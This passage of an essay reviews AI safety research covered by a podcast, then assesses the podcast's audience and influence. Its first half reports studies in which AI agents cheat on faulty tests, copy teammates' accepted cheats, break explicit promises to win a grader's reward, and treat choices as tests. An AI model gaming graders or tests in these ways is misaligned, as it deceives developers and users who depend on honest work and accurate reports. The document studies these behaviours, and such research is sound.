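Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, which Owain Evans tried to measure. His August 2024 episode covered two papers from that summer. For one of them, the Situational Awareness Dataset, he and his co-authors wrote more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Others give the model instructions that it can follow only if it knows certain facts about itself.

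All 16 models tested beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models trained as chat assistants did better than the base models they were built from, but had no such advantage on general knowledge. Training a model to be an assistant therefore seems to teach it something specifically about itself.

The other paper, "Connecting the Dots", tested whether a model can work out a fact that no training example states. In one of its five tasks, the team trained a model on the distances between known cities and a mystery city identified only by a code. One distance places the mystery city somewhere on a circle, so no single example identifies it. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris, without any of the distances in its prompt and without reasoning in writing first. Models trained on single coin flips could say whether the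 coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated rules.

DeepMind's survey had suggested limiting situational awareness as a safety technique. Evans's results make that look harder, because even if every document that states a fact is removed, a model may be able to reconstruct the fact from hints in the remaining documents.

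### Models that learn to please the grader

About a year after the survey, Krakovna wrote that the best language models seemed to have surprisingly little tendency to pursue goals, given how capable they were. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more. In this method, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well. As with human ratings, a model may learn to get high scores instead of doing what its developers want, and the two usually look identical in training.

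Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The team didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested.

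They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied. Their preferences between users and developers changed comparatively little, so the shift was mostly towards the grader.

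This looks like goal misgeneralization, but Krakovna's remedy of more diverse training data, such as moving the coin around, may not fix it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well wherever the coin is.

The experiment doesn't establish deceptive alignment. A model may pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish these motives while a grader is present. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that developers normally add.

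### Cheating that spreads

A model can also pick up bad behaviour after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, but they could also report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

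Krakovna had found it hard to tell whether a language model was gaming an objective or was just incapable. The difference is easier to tell here because the same models mostly obeyed the rule when alone.

Some of the effect came from apparent permission to cheat. When lone agents were told in a single sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had no teammates' work to look at. But cheating still spread when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. They may have learned from the rejected code that cheating was possible and how to do it.

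Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat did cheat more on a new problem, but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. So the agents seem to have been responding to what they could see at the time, without acquiring a lasting goal.

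Even so, the result complicates Hubinger's argument about copies. He expected systems with the same training to have essentially the same alignment, but in Vaid's experiments, copies of the same model behaved very differently depending on what they had seen other agents do.

### Has there been a sharp left turn?

In April 2026, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* concluded that models were getting more powerful gradually, even though companies already used them heavily in AI research. On this view, an alignment method that worked on GPT-3 doesn't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need methods that carry over from each version to the next. AI has advanced a great deal since then.

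Readers raised two good objections. One was that humans were still a bottleneck in AI research, so it was unsurprising that AI hadn't yet sped itself up dramatically. The other was that danger can rise suddenly even when capability doesn't. A model slightly too weak to fool its developers during testing looks safe, and so does a slightly stronger one that can fool them. Two of Krakovna's three claims, that alignment methods fail and that people cannot intervene, could then come true without any visible jump in capability.

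Checking whether the tests still work may therefore be more informative than measuring the speed of progress. Højmark and colleagues include a transcript in which GPT-5.5 must choose between the grader's preferred coding style and the user's. It treats the choice as a test and writes the code in the user's style. They say they picked this transcript to make the point.

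## What did the interviews add to public understanding?

Before they came on the show, Hubinger and Krakovna had mostly set out their arguments in papers and forum posts, which few outsiders would read. Robert Miles has made a career of bringing this kind of material to a wider audience. He first made videos for the YouTube channel Computerphile, then set up his own channel about AI safety.

### Robert Miles on explaining alignment

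About an hour of Miles's long 2022 episode was about communication, according to the timings in the podcast's episode notes. He and Trazzi spent 26 minutes on YouTube, 23 on a project called Stampy, and about ten at the end on Miles's new channel. Stampy was a chatbot that Miles and a community on the chat platform Discord were using to answer YouTube comments. Answering comments is worth some effort because viewers who get stuck or think an argument is flawed can't interrupt the presenter.

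Trazzi introduced Miles as not that optimistic about humanity's survival, and they spent half an hour on how to avoid doom. They also discussed regulation, whether anyone could formalise alignment, and how soon powerful AI might arrive.

Miles has explained the subject on other podcasts too. On Clearer Thinking, he discussed why it is so hard to write down what people want as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. He also covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as resources and not being switched off.

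In *Rob Miles Top AI Safety Communicator*, Miles made a much simpler complaint to Shapira, the host of the podcast Doom Debates. He said the public doesn't realise that the people running AI companies think they are building a god. According to Miles, they also think there is a double-digit percentage chance that succeeding will drive humanity extinct, and they are doing it anyway. People can understand this without knowing what a linear probe is, so if it is the main thing they are missing, a two-hour discussion of the insides of a network is an indirect way to tell them.

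Trazzi also made much shorter explainers. The first, in May 2023, covered a post by Richard Ngo that defines a "t-AGI" as a system that can outperform most human experts on most cognitive tasks, given time t. A one-hour AGI, for example, beats experts who have an hour for each task but may lose to experts who have a month. In September, Trazzi published a four-minute explainer, featuring Miles, of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's views on "doom". Four minutes is enough to explain a definition like Ngo's, but an interview is better for questions such as which tasks count, because the host can ask Ngo directly.

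### What a conversation can add to a paper

When Nanda said that induction heads occur in models with up to 70 billion parameters, Trazzi remembered smaller models in the paper and asked where that number came from. According to The Inside View's transcript, Nanda had got it by examining Chinchilla himself. Without the question, a listener would have assumed that the figure was a published result. Outsiders still could not check it, because DeepMind had not released Chinchilla.

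Nanda also described how he does research, which is hard to learn from papers because they usually present a hypothesis and then the experiments that support it. He said his most productive work is much less tidy. When a system confuses him, he plots things and follows whatever makes him curious. At other times he starts with a guess and tries to confirm it. If the experiments go very well, he gets stressed about wishful thinking and tries to break the result.

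Nanda said that researchers need strong hypotheses in order to be surprised, even though having them might seem to make a researcher less open to surprise, because it's hard to notice that a result is odd with no idea what to expect. He recommended being able to come up with several explanations in five minutes, while remembering that they are probably all wrong. This is good advice for somebody starting in the field, but most of the public will never need it.

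Researchers also discussed doubts about their own results. Burns spent about six minutes on the limits of his paper, including that it did not show a complete, robust method, though a good paper also has a limitations section. Nanda brought up the rebuttal he hadn't read. It appeared after his paper, so someone who read only the paper would not have known about it.

People speak loosely in conversation, and Trazzi encouraged this. When he posted his interview with the forecaster Peter Wildeford, he asked readers not to quote Wildeford's probabilities, which he called "armchair forecasting". In *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, Trazzi explains that he wanted guests to be able to share their intuitions without being extra careful. That makes for a better conversation, but it also puts rough guesses into a searchable transcript, where later readers may miss the warning.

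Other numbers were wrong. Katja Grace came on to discuss her survey of AI researchers, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who also worked on it, pointed out errors in the figures Trazzi posted. Trazzi asked for corrections and referred anyone doing quantitative analysis to the survey's write-up. The transcripts also contain mistakes. Nanda's lists "Entropic" instead of Anthropic among his past employers.

Listeners had good alternatives for the technical content. AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is organised around papers, and its host, Daniel Filan, takes guests through their results in detail. Nanda had already explained much of the same work, including grokking, there and on Machine Learning Street Talk before Trazzi interviewed him on *The Inside View*. That interview is more useful for learning how Nanda came to work on alignment. He had decided that alignment mattered well before he was excited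 about it, and he nearly took a job in finance. Then he realised that his reluctance came mostly from a feeling that the field was messy, and that he had never checked what the work involved.

Trazzi also talked to people who disagreed with the alignment researchers, and wrote on the EA Forum that talking to sceptics had shown him where arguments about alignment might be wrong or overconfident. In February 2024 he recorded a conversation with his friend Emil Wallner, who favoured open-source AI and faster progress, and confronted him about AI risk. Trazzi labelled a section more than an hour and a half in as what Wallner had changed his mind about, which was that people could misuse AI to create exploits that spread quickly. The change was real but fairly narrow. Wallner had said earlier that he was not scared of AI systems improving themselves.

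### How many people watched

Trazzi recorded an hour-long retrospective on the podcast in January 2024. Early that year, he also asked donors on Manifund for $40,000 to make 52 explainers and podcasts, or about $770 per video, including his salary. At the time, 16 Patreon supporters were giving him about $100 a month in total.

In the proposal, Trazzi reported that most episodes got 500 to 1,000 audio plays, counting a download or more than a minute of listening as a play. The most popular interviews drew much larger audiences on YouTube, where those with Miles and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach had 35,000 views each and one with Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, had 16,000. Miles and Bach were already well known, so many of their viewers may have watched because of the guest.

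Most viewers also left early. Trazzi later said people watched an average of 12% of his most viewed podcasts. For the Miles interview, that would be about 20 minutes, so the average viewer would have left before the discussion of Stampy and more than an hour before the part about avoiding doom. The total still comes to about 12,000 hours of viewing, and some people presumably watched to the end. The 12% figure is more worrying when a guest's caveats come late, as with Burns, who didn't get to the limits of his paper until two hours and eleven minutes in.

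In an undated forum comment, Trazzi estimated that the podcaster Lex Fridman reached between one and ten million people per episode. Even the low estimate is almost 30 times the views of the Miles interview. Trazzi asked whether funders had considered persuading hosts like Fridman to invite more speakers from effective altruism, and guessed that $20,000 to $100,000 per episode would be enough. But a general-interest host would be less likely than Trazzi to ask which models a paper had tested.

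Trazzi himself moved towards other formats. In May and June 2024 he published 23 videos, including eight walkthroughs of papers and four animated explainers. Trazzi writes in *Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Tens Of Millions* that he later raised $143,000 in a year for his documentary about SB-1047. That is more than three times what he had asked for to make all 52 videos.

### Whether anyone learned anything

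Austin Chen gave the Manifund proposal a token donation and explained his hesitation. The YouTube views were rather low, and he didn't know whether the videos had helped anyone. Chen, who posts as Austin, later co-wrote an attempt to compare channels of this kind. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, start with the number of minutes people spend watching a channel and multiply it by three scores:

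- Audience: 1 is a person chosen at random from all of humanity, and more influential or useful viewers score higher.
- Fidelity: how well a minute of the video gets an important message across, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video.
- Alignment of message: from −1 to 1, depending on how much the evaluator wants people to hear the message.

They then divide the adjusted minutes by the channel's cost, including the value of unpaid work. Good channels got 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, while long podcasts did worse.

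They gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality score of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's. Trazzi pointed out that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles. He also thought they had overrated podcasts in general by assuming by default that people watch a third of each video, almost three times his own figure.

The argument continued in the comments on the EA Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, where Trazzi proposed a score of 2.7 for his channel, more than 13 times the original score for the same videos. He gave the audience a 6, partly because advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand playbacks, which seemed high for YouTube. Quite a few people he had met at AI safety organisations and training programmes had also told him they discovered AI safety through the podcast.

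Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable. He guessed that the channel was so niche that many of its viewers were already interested in AI safety. Such an audience counts in the podcast's favour in this formula, because Abramovitch and Austin especially want to reach people who might work on the problem. But it weakens the case that the interviews informed the public.

The podcast's supporters also suggest an audience of insiders, though supporters are not typical viewers. Trazzi named 15 Patreon supporters in the notes to an August 2023 episode, and three of them (Wallner, Jesse Hoogland and Vincent Weisser) had been guests on the show. Another supporter, Cameron Holmes, described himself as an outsider. He wrote on Manifund that the podcast had helped introduce him to alignment and its key concepts, and had given him things he hadn't got from Miles's videos. Kunvar Thaman, who had listened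 to almost all of the 2022 and 2023 episodes, thought they were especially useful to people starting a career in AI safety.

At least a few people learned something from the interviews, and some of them went on to work in the field. It's hard to say how many, because Trazzi is much more likely to meet someone who joined an AI safety organisation than someone who watched for 20 minutes and forgot about it. There is somewhat better evidence that Miles's own videos had an influence. Marcus Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch met most of the 50 at social gatherings, and he acknowledged that his sample was biased towards San Francisco and AI safety.

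None of this measures whether viewers understood the ideas. A viewer could watch all of the Burns interview and still think that a successful probe proves a model knows the truth. To measure what viewers learned, somebody would have to ask them to explain the idea before and after watching.

Minutes watched are an even worse guide for short clips. Trazzi counted 4.15 million minutes of viewing on his TikTok channel in just under three months of 2025, nearly six times the estimate for the whole Miles interview. Most of the clips he was posting by then came from other people's interviews. He initially scored the clips' fidelity at 0.9, almost as high as his score for Miles. Nanda objected that most people on TikTok are idly scrolling and aren't in the frame of mind to follow an argument. Trazzi agreed that 0.9 was much too high and halved it.

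Nanda had some evidence from his own videos that talking through a paper can help. He once recorded himself rambling for three hours about a paper he had co-written, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they listened to the recording. Trazzi said he listened to Nanda's walkthroughs at the gym, but Nanda objected that he hadn't made them a podcast precisely because they were full of diagrams.
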